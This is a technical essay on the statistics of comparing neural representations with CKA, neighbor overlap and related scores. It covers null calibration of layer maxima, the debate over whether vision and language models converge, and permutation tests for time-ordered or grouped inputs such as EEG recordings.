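The scores are unstable because different columns of a pure-noise matrix have no true covariance, so the numerator and denominator of full-population CKA are both 0 and the ratio is undefined. The estimates of all three HSIC terms scatter around 0. In about half of all samples, the product under the square root is negative and the score is undefined. In the others, the score is one noise term divided by another, with a typical size near 1. More inputs don't help, because the numerator and denominator shrink together.

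Real recordings are usually safer because their neurons do covary, but the relative error of each corrected denominator term is still at least about 2γ/(nQ). This minimum is 1.5% with 200 inputs, 200 neurons and a γ of 300, but it rises to 100% with 100 inputs, 20 neurons and a γ of 1,000, which makes the corrected score useless.

The high scores under a shared signal have a different cause. The simulated signal had a low rank, meaning that a few common factors generated it, and noise was added to it. Suppose both systems contain the same five factors, which account for a fifth of each feature's variance, and the rest is noise that is independent between features. γ is then 125. With 128 features on each side, population CKA for those features is about 0.51, because they are mostly noise. In an unlimited population of such features, the noise averages out, so full-population CKA is 1. Debiased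 CKA estimates the first quantity and the corrected score estimates the second, so their values of about 0.51 and about 1 are both correct.

### Recorded features or the population behind them

The choice between the two scores depends on which of these quantities we want. The main simulation of Chun and colleagues can also be read as comparing two untrained network layers, since each "neuron" is a random weighted sum of the inputs. With 200 features per layer and inputs with an effective dimension of 300, the earlier formula for random layers gives a population CKA of 0.40. This is the correct value if the 200 features are the whole layer. The simulation counts it as badly biased because it takes the true value to be 1, which is the CKA of two layers of unlimited width.

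A trained network's units are normally all available, and the next layer receives input only from them, so we have no reason to correct for missing units. In a brain, the recorded neurons depend on where a surgeon placed the electrodes, but researchers want to learn about the whole region. The dimensionality paper makes the same distinction and provides a separate estimator for cases in which every neuron is observed and only the inputs are a sample.

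| Comparison | Where to leave out self-pairs |
|---|---|
| Two complete network layers | Nowhere |
| A complete network layer and a neural recording | The recording's term in the denominator |
| Recordings from two animals | Both terms in the denominator |
| Two presentations to the same neurons | Both terms in the denominator, and the numerator |

All four comparisons still need the correction for a limited number of inputs. A layer counts as a recording if an analyst uses only a random subset of its units to save memory.

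The right approach for fMRI is less clear. A scan can cover every voxel in a region, so the voxels aren't a small sample of a larger set. But each voxel pools many neurons, so the voxels aren't a random sample of single neurons either. Leaving out self-pairs would still remove noise that is independent between voxels, but the corrected score would describe a hypothetical region with unlimited voxels of the same kind. I would report debiased CKA as the main score, with the corrected score beside it, and state the number of voxels.

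## Null calibration and the dispute over converging models (2026)

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from images and the other from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Testing this means comparing whole models of very different sizes, which introduces a source of error beyond those that debiasing removes.

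The evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. A vision model processes the pictures, a language model processes the captions, and a score measures how similar the two geometries are. The main score was neighbor overlap. For each picture, this is the share of matches between the ten pictures most similar to it in the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own caption in the language model. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models. CKA also rises with model size.

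Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, the layer maximum. Gröger and colleagues note that this practice is common in machine learning and in comparisons of networks with brains. For models with 24 and 32 layers, the maximum is taken over 768 layer pairs.

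### Why the layer maximum rises by chance

A die roll averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8. Likewise, the highest of 768 chance scores is above the average chance score, and this gap tends to grow with depth because deeper models have more layer pairs to pick from.

Gröger and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Suppose chance scores have mean μ and an upper tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum over M layer pairs is then at most μ + 3σ√(ln M), even if neighboring layers are nearly identical. The expected maximum grows slowly with M. For independent normal scores, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 scores and 3.9 for 10,000.

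In the test, two artificial models had between 2 and 128 layers each. Every layer was independent noise, with eight times as many features as inputs. The maximum plug-in CKA across layers rose with the number of layers, as predicted.

For CKA, however, this kind of luck raises the scores only slightly. With 1,024 inputs and noise of that shape, the standard deviation across layer pairs is only about 0.0002, so the highest of 16,384 scores should exceed the average by less than 0.001. The average itself is already 0.89 because of the width of the layers.

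In real models, differences in null baseline between layers matter more. The baseline of plug-in CKA depends on the effective dimensions of the two layers, so it can be 0.10 for one layer pair and 0.18 for another. If the two models are unrelated, the layer maximum will be about 0.18, since it comes from the pair with the highest baseline. A single layer with a high effective dimension can therefore raise the layer maximum, even if that layer has nothing in common with the other model.

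### One shuffle for all layers

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by applying the permutation test to the number that a paper actually reports. For a layer maximum, their null calibration works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest, s.
2. Put the captions in a random order. Apply this one order to every layer of the language model, recompute all the layer pairs, and keep the highest score.
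3. Repeat step 2 with new random orders, for example 500 times.
4. Sort all 501 maxima, including the true one, and let τ be the 476th from the bottom. At most 25 of them, or 5%, can then be higher than τ.
5. Report the calibrated score, max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A layer maximum of 0.38 with a threshold of 0.18 becomes (0.38 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.24. A perfect score of 1 remains 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the inputs are exchangeable and the models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5% of the time. The proof is the same as for a single pair of layers because it holds for any score, including one that involves a search.

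Every layer has to receive the same shuffle because the layers of a model resemble one another. If layer 10 happens to score high under some shuffle, layer 11 probably does too. Separate shuffles would remove this dependence, so each shuffled maximum would be taken over what are effectively many more independent scores, which usually makes the threshold too high.

Taking the maximum again after each shuffle is just as important. If we instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest calibrated score, each unrelated pair would still have a 5% chance of passing its own threshold. With 100 independent pairs, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. This failure also appeared in the noise experiment, where scores calibrated pair by pair still grew with depth.

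Westfall and Young described the procedure for maxima in 1993, and brain imaging researchers have long used it to search thousands of voxels. According to Gröger and colleagues, nobody had previously applied it to representational similarity. Their version also works with other summaries, such as the average of the best few layer pairs. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card.

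### When calibration recovers the true value

A calibrated score of 0 means "no more than chance", but a score of 0.25 does not necessarily mean a population CKA of 0.25. In one case it does, if we set τ to the null baseline instead of the 5% threshold.

In the shared-signal model with the same number of features d in both systems, plug-in CKA has an expected value of about

b + (1 − b)c

where c is the population CKA and b = d/(n + d) is the null baseline. Subtracting b and dividing by 1 − b leaves exactly c. With as many features as inputs, the baseline is 0.5 and a population CKA of 0.25 has an expected score of 0.625. Calibration gives (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which is 0.25.

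This stops working when the two effective dimensions differ. Let b_K and b_L be the measured effective dimensions divided by n − 1, so that the null baseline is √(b_K b_L). If all inputs are equally far from the average input, the earlier relation between plug-in and debiased CKA gives

calibrated CKA = debiased CKA × √[ (1 − b_K)(1 − b_L) ] / [ 1 − √(b_K b_L) ]

The factor on the right is 1 when b_K equals b_L and smaller otherwise. With b_K = 0.8 and b_L = 0.1, it is 0.59, so a debiased score of 0.25 becomes a calibrated score of 0.15. The calibration formula assumes that two systems in perfect agreement would score 1, but plug-in CKA can only be 1 if both systems have the same effective dimension. Comparing a narrow vision model with progressively wider language models can therefore show a decline caused by the calibration.

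Using the 5% threshold instead of the mean lowers the score further. With 1,024 inputs and one pair of layers, the threshold is at most a few thousandths above the mean, so the choice hardly matters. But with only 20 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA is about 0.13, and a score of 0.19 would shrink to 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues tested both versions on noise, along with z-scores, which divide the excess over the mean by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. The mean and threshold versions both lowered the scores for unrelated data to the right level. The z-scores were unreliable when the shuffled scores were skewed.

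### The 204 model pairs

The main study by Gröger and colleagues repeats the experiment of Huh and colleagues with 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia. It compares 17 vision models with 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, for a total of 204 model pairs. The ratio of features to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8, so plug-in CKA could have almost any baseline, depending on how strongly the features correlate.

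For each score, they computed the correlation between the layer maximum and the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbor overlap, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found the same contrast with captioned videos, though neighbor overlap rose clearly with the size of the language model only for the larger video models.

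The trend in linear CKA is weaker after calibration, but a correlation of 0.45 remains. It is hard to say how certain this is, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models and therefore only 12 levels of capability. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to reach 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The choice of vision models also matters. The RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA, was computed only for the 48 pairs that involve the DINOv2 vision models, where the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

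Neighbor overlap was bound to keep its trend after calibration, because calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount from every score. If the pairing is random, each of the ten neighbors in one model has a chance of 10/1,023 of being among the ten in the other, so the baseline is 0.0098 for every layer of every model. This is an advantage of neighbor overlap, since width and effective dimension cannot inflate it, but it also means that the trend's survival is not additional evidence of convergence.

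The size of the overlap depends on the number of inputs, however. Shi and colleagues measured neighbor overlap between vision and language models on growing sets of photographs. With ten neighbors, the median overlap fell from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap went from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. A larger set contains closer neighbors, so the comparison is finer. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors from 10 to 100, in proportion to the number of photographs, the overlap was nearly stable.

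With a Gaussian kernel of very small bandwidth, plug-in CKA was near 1 for all models, and calibration reduced it to about 0. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that different models place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. The evidence for this is weak, because such a narrow kernel makes the Gram matrices close to the identity for almost any data, so they contain little information about distances. At larger bandwidths, the similarity was significant, although its trend flattened after calibration.

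They suggest that different training objectives stretch the distances while preserving their order. Shi and colleagues checked this on 136 model pairs by fitting curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. A straight line explained most of what any increasing curve could. In the typical pair, the best increasing curve explained only an additional 0.04% to 0.12% of the discrepancy, so for these models the order of the distances differs too.

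### Why significance does not settle the trend

All 204 model pairs were significant at the 5% level, for both CKA and neighbor overlap. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, because the permutation test only tests whether a vision model and a language model have anything in common, while the convergence hypothesis is that larger models have more in common than smaller ones. If every pair had a calibrated score of 0.2, every pair would be significant, but there would be no trend with model size.

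Even very weak similarity can also be statistically significant here. With 1,024 inputs and many effective dimensions, a test of a single layer pair has 80% power to detect a population CKA of 0.0035, so any two models that both distinguish animals from buildings should pass.

The p-values also do not show which pairs are more similar, because most were about 0.002, the smallest value possible with 500 shuffles. A pair that scores slightly above every shuffle gets the same p-value as one that scores far above them all.

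If all 204 pairs were unrelated, about ten of these p-values would still fall below 0.05. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/204, or about 0.000245. A test with m shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so reaching this level takes at least 4,079 shuffles. With 500 shuffles, no pair could pass, however similar its models were.

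Gröger and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/204. A single pair with a p-value of 0.002 would fail, but nine such pairs would all pass because 0.05 × 9/204 is 0.0022. If all 204 p-values are at most 0.05, all 204 pass. Therefore, 500 shuffles were enough for this correction.

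Researchers who need to guard against even one false positive can run the 4,079 shuffles. At the reported speed, this takes about five minutes for a model pair with 768 layer pairs and less than a day for 204 such model pairs. A faster way is to extend the layer maximum to all the model pairs. All the models saw the same images and captions, so we can apply one shuffle to all the language models at once and keep the highest score among all 204 pairs. A model pair passes if its score exceeds 95% of these overall maxima, and 999 shuffles are enough. Debiased CKA suits this method because its chance scores have the same mean and standard deviation for every pair of layers. With plug-in CKA, the pairs with the highest baselines would set the threshold for all the others.

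### Links instead of distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis rests on a contrast between neighbor overlap, which is local, and CKA, which is global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbor overlap also compares only which inputs are neighbors, while CKA compares numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the trend in neighbor overlap survives calibration while the trend in CKA weakens.

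To separate these, they add a global score that ignores numerical values. For each model, they build a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links. They also make stricter versions of both scores, in which a shared neighbor or link counts fully only if its length is the same in both models.

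You et al. calibrate all their scores with the method of Gröger et al., applying the same shuffle to all layers and recomputing the maximum each time. The tree score stayed well above chance and generally rose with model capability, as neighbor overlap did. Requiring lengths to agree weakened both scores and flattened their trends. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both near and far, and much less on distances.

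The calibration probably does not distort their basic scores. Averaged over all shuffles, two trees share two of their 1,023 links regardless of the models, so tree overlap has a fixed baseline, as neighbor overlap does. The strictest comparison of lengths is harder to interpret. A link whose relative length differs by 1% between two models has a weight of 0.99 under the most tolerant setting, 0.37 under the middle one and almost zero under the strictest. If two models share 50 links whose lengths typically differ by 30%, all 50 together count for about a hundredth of one link under the strictest setting. The trend would then be flat whether or not the models converge.

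Shi and colleagues also doubt that tree overlap is a global score. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and those links make up at least half of it. In their vision-language pairs, nearest-neighbor links were about 88% of the links that two trees shared, compared with 85% expected from a random selection of links. The other shared links, which join separate groups of neighbors, were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but their number had no clear trend with model size.

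### The layer that sets the threshold

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues examined the calibration itself, starting their argument from the differences in null baseline between layer pairs. After a shuffle, the highest score almost always comes from a pair with a very high baseline, so the threshold should be slightly above the highest baseline of any pair. The true maximum, however, can come from a different pair.

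This happened with BLOOMZ, a family of five language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. The threshold was always within 0.003 of the highest baseline, which also confirms that chance adds very little. In all but one model, the highest baseline came from the first two layers. The true maximum usually came from near the last layer.

From the smallest BLOOMZ model to the largest, the average layer maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384. The threshold rose by almost the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184, because the effective dimension of the early layers had grown. Subtracting the threshold from the maximum leaves 0.20 for both models, which removes the trend. But for the layer pairs that produced the maximum, the threshold stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. Calibrating with thresholds in that range gives at most 0.26 for the smallest model and at least 0.30 for the largest, so an increase remains.

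The calibration by Gröger and colleagues is still a valid test, because if the models were unrelated, their layer maximum would be near the highest baseline. Using the excess over this threshold to measure similarity and compare it between models is a problem, because the excess depends on the effective dimension of layers that may have nothing to do with the match.

Shi and colleagues measured the trend within each family as the rank correlation between the size of the language model and its score, averaged over 17 vision models:

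| Language models | Number of sizes | Parameters | Layer maximum of CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration reversed the trend for LLaMA-1 and barely changed it for Pythia. This difference is consistent with the argument, because Pythia's layer maximum grew by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold grew by 0.006. In the other three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score.

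For the newly added models, they predicted the thresholds from each model's features alone, before computing any score between a new language model and a vision model. Combined with the uncalibrated scores, the predicted thresholds were enough to determine how two models would rank after calibration in 30 of 34 comparisons for OpenLLaMA and 352 of 357 for Pythia, and all of these rankings were correct. This is strong evidence that they know what sets the threshold. They also reported their failures, such as predicting that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10 when it fell by only 0.034.

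Mismatched layers do not fully explain the reversal. For LLaMA-1, they also calibrated each layer pair with its own threshold before taking the maximum. They predicted that the trend would keep its sign, but it reversed again, to −0.88. With only three sizes each, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA cannot show a significant trend in either direction, because one in six random orders of three models is perfectly increasing.

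### Trends at fixed layers

Shi and colleagues avoided the search by choosing two layers of each model in advance, the middle and the last. When they used the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign at both depths in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since the result is evidence against the claim that calibration makes the trend disappear.

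But the preprocessing turns out to matter as much as the layer. The standard procedure first limits every feature to a maximum size, set separately for each model, and then scales each input's features to a total length of 1. Leaving out the first step reversed the trends for the middle layer of BLOOMZ:

| Middle layer of BLOOMZ | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CKA minus its null baseline | 0.70 | −1.00 |
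| Neighbor overlap minus its null baseline | 0.84 | −0.92 |

The −1.00 means that CKA fell at every step from a smaller to a larger language model, for all 17 vision models. CKA was also only 0.007 to 0.014 without the limit, compared with 0.113 to 0.130 with it. A likely reason is that a few features of these language models have enormous values, which dominate every inner product unless they are limited. It isn't obvious whether they should be. The trend in neighbor overlap also reversed, so the Aristotelian hypothesis depends on this choice too.

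The number of features did not itself drive the trend. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its 128 strongest directions of variation, the CKA trends at the middle and last layers changed by at most 0.07. Gröger and colleagues had found that the threshold rises with the number of features within two families of vision models, possibly because effective dimension also grew in those models.

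A researcher can search for the best-matching layers without inflating the score by choosing the layer pair on half of the inputs and computing debiased CKA for that pair on the other half. Because the choice doesn't depend on the second half, chance similarity there can't favor the chosen pair. Splitting the inputs doubles the standard deviation of chance scores, but it is still only about 0.003 for 512 inputs.

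### The conflict over debiased CKA

The two studies contradict each other most directly on debiased CKA. Across Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs, its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less in every family, and changed its correlation from 0.37 to 0.36 when they combined the families.

Several differences could contribute:

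- **Models.** The first study has 12 language models from three families. The second has 11 from the same three families, plus the seven Pythia models.
- **Correlation.** Gröger and colleagues compute an ordinary correlation with capability over all pairs at once, which mixes trends within a family with differences between families. The main results of Shi and colleagues are rank correlations with size within each family.
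- **Protocol.** Both calibrate the layer maximum. But small differences in how they extract and preprocess features could matter, given what happened to BLOOMZ.

These differences can explain why the uncalibrated correlations are 0.65 in one study and 0.37 in the other, but they do not easily explain why calibration would remove the trend. Debiased CKA has a null baseline of exactly 0 for every pair of layers, and with 1,024 inputs its chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.0014. Whatever the shape of their distribution, this puts the 5% threshold for a single layer pair no higher than about 0.006. That bound does not apply to the maximum over several hundred layer pairs, but if chance scores are roughly normal, the maximum's threshold is also about 0.006.

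If every model pair has nearly the same threshold, calibration subtracts nearly the same number from every score and divides by nearly the same number, which barely changes an ordinary correlation. For the correlation to fall from 0.65 to −0.01, the thresholds would have to differ between model pairs by about as much as the scores do. The layer maxima in the BLOOMZ comparison exceed their own baselines by more than 0.2, so threshold differences of a few thousandths should have no visible effect.

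The theory therefore favors the result of Shi and colleagues. The implementation of debiased CKA is unlikely to explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues report that their implementation matches the code of Gröger and colleagues. Checking the 204 thresholds for debiased CKA would show where the difference arises. If they lie within a few thousandths of one another, calibration cannot have removed the trend.

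The uncalibrated correlation of 0.65 is already a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis. Debiased and calibrated CKA agree closely in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, which they present as a sign that calibration removes the same bias as debiasing. If so, debiasing alone should have removed most of the trend that comes from width, but in their data it lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.65.

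## When inputs are ordered or grouped (2026)

Both sides in the dispute over whether models converge shuffle separate image-caption pairs. In many other data sets, the inputs are related to each other. Successive frames of a video look alike, neighboring words of a text share a topic, consecutive windows of a brain recording reflect the same mood, and several photographs may show the same teapot. Such inputs are not exchangeable, so the proof that a permutation test controls the false positive rate does not apply to them.

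When inputs are ordered, free shuffling, in which any input can go anywhere, breaks the pairing but also scrambles the order within the second system, turning a smooth sequence into a jumpy one. Smooth sequences line up by chance much more often than jumpy ones, so the shuffled scores are too low and too close together, and the p-values come out too small.

### Two signals that drift

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in 1926, using an apparent correlation between mortality and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with slowly drifting firing rates and a running speed that drifted independently of them. A standard regression test, like shuffling, treats trials as independent. The test was significant in all 1,000 simulations.

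A signal that is high for the first half of a session and low for the second changes only once, even if the session contains 200 inputs. Two unrelated signals of this kind will often move together or in opposite directions, and CKA gives the same score in both cases.

Suppose each system has one feature, and each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh noise. If the systems are unrelated, plug-in CKA averages about 9.5/n for long recordings, but only 1/n after free shuffling. A test at the 5% level based on free shuffling therefore gives a false positive about 53% of the time. With 0.5 in place of 0.9, the rate is about 13%. A longer recording doesn't help, because both averages shrink in proportion to 1/n.

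*A Kernel Independence Test for Random Processes* (Chwialkowski and Gretton, 2014) ran HSIC tests on unrelated series of this type with 1,200 values each. The false positive rate under shuffling rose as the series became smoother. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) measured false positive rates of 96.5% to 99.5% under shuffling in a related kernel test of whether two sets of sounds have the same distribution.

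Choosing layers on one half of the inputs and scoring them on the other has the same problem. With random halves, most frames have a close neighbor in the other half. When Harris cross-validated predictions on randomly chosen trials, unrelated neurons appeared to predict behavior in every simulation. With contiguous blocks of trials, they still appeared to do so in 54% or 92% of simulations, depending on the kind of behavior.

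### The bias in debiased CKA

Debiased CKA is also inaccurate on such data, because the unbiased HSIC estimator assumes that different inputs are independent draws. It removes the products that pair an input with itself but keeps those that pair consecutive video frames, which are almost identical.

If each system has 1,000 independent features of variance 1, all drifting as above, the similarity of two adjacent frames averages 900 in each system. The product of the two similarities then averages 810,000 even if the systems are unrelated, whereas it would average 0 for independent inputs. Deleting the diagonals of the Gram matrices leaves a band of high values on either side of each diagonal.

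Averaging the numerator and the denominator separately, as for unrelated noise, gives

expected debiased CKA ≈ DS / (n + DS)

for unrelated systems that each have an effective dimension of D with unlimited inputs. S measures the smoothness the systems have in common. To get it, we multiply the two systems' autocorrelations (a signal's correlation with itself some number of steps earlier) at each distance in time, and add up the products over all distances except zero, in both directions. In the example, S is 8.5. The formula for plug-in CKA with independent inputs has D where this one has DS, so debiased CKA is as inflated here as plug-in CKA would be with independent inputs and 8.5 times as many features.

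The table gives expected scores for two unrelated systems with 1,200 frames and 1,000 features each.

| Correlation between successive frames | Plug-in CKA | Plug-in CKA after free shuffling | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

The shuffled average falls as the frames become more alike, because the measured effective dimension falls. Debiased CKA always averages 0 after free shuffling, so this shuffling doesn't reveal, for either version, that 0.88 is a chance score. The bias shrinks slowly as frames are added and would still be 0.08 with 100,000 frames. With an effective dimension of 20, the expected score for 1,200 frames is 0.12.

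The limit theorem of Chwialkowski and Gretton implies the same bias. For unrelated series, n times the unbiased HSIC estimate approaches a weighted sum of terms τ² − 1, where each τ is a normal variable with mean 0. If the inputs are independent, every τ has variance 1 and the sum has mean zero, but in smooth series the correlations over time raise that variance and make the mean positive.

### Circular shifts

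Chwialkowski and Gretton shift one sequence relative to the other instead of shuffling it. With a shift of 100, frame 1 of the first system is paired with frame 101 of the second, and frames shifted past the end wrap around to the start. This changes only the pairing, so each system keeps its own smoothness. In their simulations, the false positive rate stayed at 5% however smooth the series were.

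They also compared the methods on exchange rates, checking whether a simple model's errors still depended on earlier prices. Both methods found a strong relation at one delay. Among the other delays, shuffling flagged four and shifting flagged two, compared with about 1.8 expected by chance.

Circular shifts can also calibrate CKA for brain recordings. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether EEG foundation models become more alike as they improve. These models are networks pretrained on large collections of EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The data came from six people who watched ten episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, totaling 180 minutes. The researchers compared 14 models from five families on 1,080 ten-second windows, using linear CKA and five-nearest-neighbor overlap.

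For each pair of models, Waehner and colleagues recomputed the layer maximum under all 1,079 possible shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,080. They then subtracted the mean of the shifted maxima from the unshifted maximum. All 78 pairs of models from different families exceeded their shifted scores at the 5% significance level on neighbor overlap, and 75 did on CKA, compared with about four expected by chance on each measure.

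They argue that free shuffling would have overstated the significance, but they report no results from it, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of shuffling method mattered for these pairs. It is unsurprising that nearly all pairs passed, because all 14 models processed the same EEG, and even untrained networks can agree when they receive the same inputs.

The trend is more informative. Models whose outputs better predicted 16 standard EEG measures, such as the power in a frequency band, were more similar to models from other families (p = 0.003 for neighbor overlap and 0.007 for CKA). These p-values match those from a standard test that treats the 14 models as independent, but the analysis first subtracted each family's average, leaving only nine independent values. Correcting for this raises the p-values to about 0.02 and 0.03. Parameter count did not order the models consistently.

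The comparison with vision models is the best argument for shifting. Neighbor overlap between one EEG family, FEMBA, and the vision model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model. The shifted baseline rose about as much, so the excess over it did not grow consistently. Free shuffling could not have shown this because it gives neighbor overlap the same baseline for every model, which is an advantage only when the inputs are exchangeable.

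Some of the smoothness comes from the language models' inputs, which included the caption of every four-second clip that a window overlapped, so adjacent windows could share a caption. After the shifted mean was subtracted, EEG models that predicted the standard measures better had higher CKA with language models, while neighbor overlap showed no consistent pattern.

Subtracting the mean chance score removes the inflation for unrelated systems but leaves the scale compressed. In the example with 1,000 drifting features, a population CKA of 0.25 gives an expected debiased score of 0.91, an excess of only 0.03 over the chance score of 0.88. Dividing this excess by 1 minus the chance score recovers 0.25. Waehner and colleagues only subtract, so two equally similar pairs of models can have different excesses if one pair changes more smoothly over time.

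### What shifting assumes

Trying every shift makes the p-value exact only if one of the sequences is circularly stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time and the transition from its end to its beginning is statistically like any other transition. Waehner and colleagues assume this holds approximately.

A steady trend violates it badly. Suppose an electrode's contact worsens at a constant rate during a film that steadily darkens. If each system has only that one feature, CKA is 1 for the true pairing, but it averages 0.2 over the shifts and never reaches 1. With 1,080 windows, the p-value is 1/1,080, although nothing connects the electrode with the film.

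Even without a trend, wrapping a shifted series around creates a jump where the last frame meets the first. Harris found that this jump makes shifted data fit worse than real data, so the true pairing looks better by comparison and the test produces too many false positives. His signals had about two large changes in 200 trials, so one more jump mattered. Chwialkowski and Gretton used series that were six times as long and mostly had short-range dependence, which probably explains why they saw no such problem.

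Short recordings also limit the test. With n inputs there are n alignments, so reaching the 5% level takes at least 20 inputs. Nearby shifts give similar scores. If a signal takes 50 windows to change, a recording of 200 windows has only about four distinct alignments, and splitting each window in half doesn't add more. Chwialkowski and Gretton leave out small shifts, where related systems still partly match. This can make real relations easier to detect, but the remaining shifts no longer form a group, so the test loses its exact guarantee.

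Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the wrap-around:

1. Take the middle stretch of one sequence, leaving out N inputs at each end.
2. Score it against the simultaneous stretch of the other sequence.
3. Slide the second stretch up to N steps earlier and up to N steps later, and score each position.
4. At the 5% level with N = 19, declare a relation only if the simultaneous score beats all 38 others.

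If the systems are unrelated and the sliding sequence is stationary, the chance that a given position scores higher than every other position within N steps is at most 1/(N + 1). Two positions no more than N steps apart cannot both be such peaks, so any run of N + 1 positions contains at most one. Stationarity makes every position equally likely to be a peak. Using 1/(2N + 1) instead, because there are 2N + 1 scores, can make the true false positive rate nearly twice the nominal one.

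In Harris's simulations with drifting neurons, this test gave false positives 2.7% to 2.9% of the time and found 89% to 100% of the real relations. It works with any score, including debiased CKA and the layer maximum, but it discards 2N inputs, which is worthwhile when that means losing 38 of a recording's 1,080 windows.

The *wild bootstrap* of Chwialkowski and colleagues keeps the inputs in their original order and gives each one a random weight that changes slowly over time. It multiplies the two centered Gram matrices entry by entry, then multiplies each product by the weights of its two inputs. Neighboring inputs have similar weights, so their products remain, while products of distant inputs average out. On the same kind of series, the wild bootstrap performed about as well as circular shifts, but it still requires stationarity. The test in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series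 via RKHS Embedding* (2026) splits the sample instead of rearranging it, and also requires stationarity.

### Shuffling within blocks or moving whole blocks

Photographs of objects have no timeline to shift. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that grouped inputs need restricted permutations, which can take two forms.

Suppose 80 photographs show eight objects, with ten photographs of each. Shuffling within blocks pairs, for example, a photograph of a teapot with another photograph of the same teapot. This preserves any agreement about the objects, so the test checks whether the systems also agree about differences between photographs of one object, such as viewpoint. Two systems that recognize objects perfectly and ignore everything else would not pass.

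Moving whole blocks pairs all the teapot photographs in one system with, say, all the truck photographs in the other. Photographs of the same object still lie close together in both systems, so the test measures whether the two systems represent the same objects as alike. It requires exchangeable objects and blocks of equal size.

| Rearrangement | Hypothesis under test | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
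| Free shuffle | No relation at all, with 80 exchangeable photographs | 7 × 10¹¹⁸ |
| Within blocks | No relation among photographs of one object | 3 × 10⁵² |
| Whole blocks | No relation between the two arrangements of objects | 40,320 |

With eight blocks, the p-value can be as low as 0.000025, but four blocks have only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.042. That is too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests. Taking more photographs of the same four objects doesn't lower that minimum.

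Grouping also biases the debiased estimate. If half of each feature's variance comes from the object, each photograph has a correlation of 0.5 with nine others, and S is 9 × 0.25, or 2.25. With an effective dimension of 20, two systems that arrange the eight objects in unrelated ways have an expected debiased CKA of about 0.36. Averaging the ten photographs of each object before computing the score removes this bias. But it leaves only eight inputs, for which chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, and it discards any similarity in how the systems represent individual photographs.

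Blocks are also useful for recordings. If the ten episodes in the EEG study are equally long, whole episodes can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways without cutting a scene. Longer blocks preserve more of the smoothness but allow fewer arrangements.

A researcher who has several separate recordings can shuffle the recordings. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) treats each recording as a single input for HSIC, so trends within a recording do not invalidate the test. Harris similarly pairs the neural data from one session with the behavior from another, and recommends at least five sessions. This works only if the sessions are exchangeable. If an animal tires and its electrodes deteriorate from one day to the next, the test will find a relation between the behavior and the neural data.

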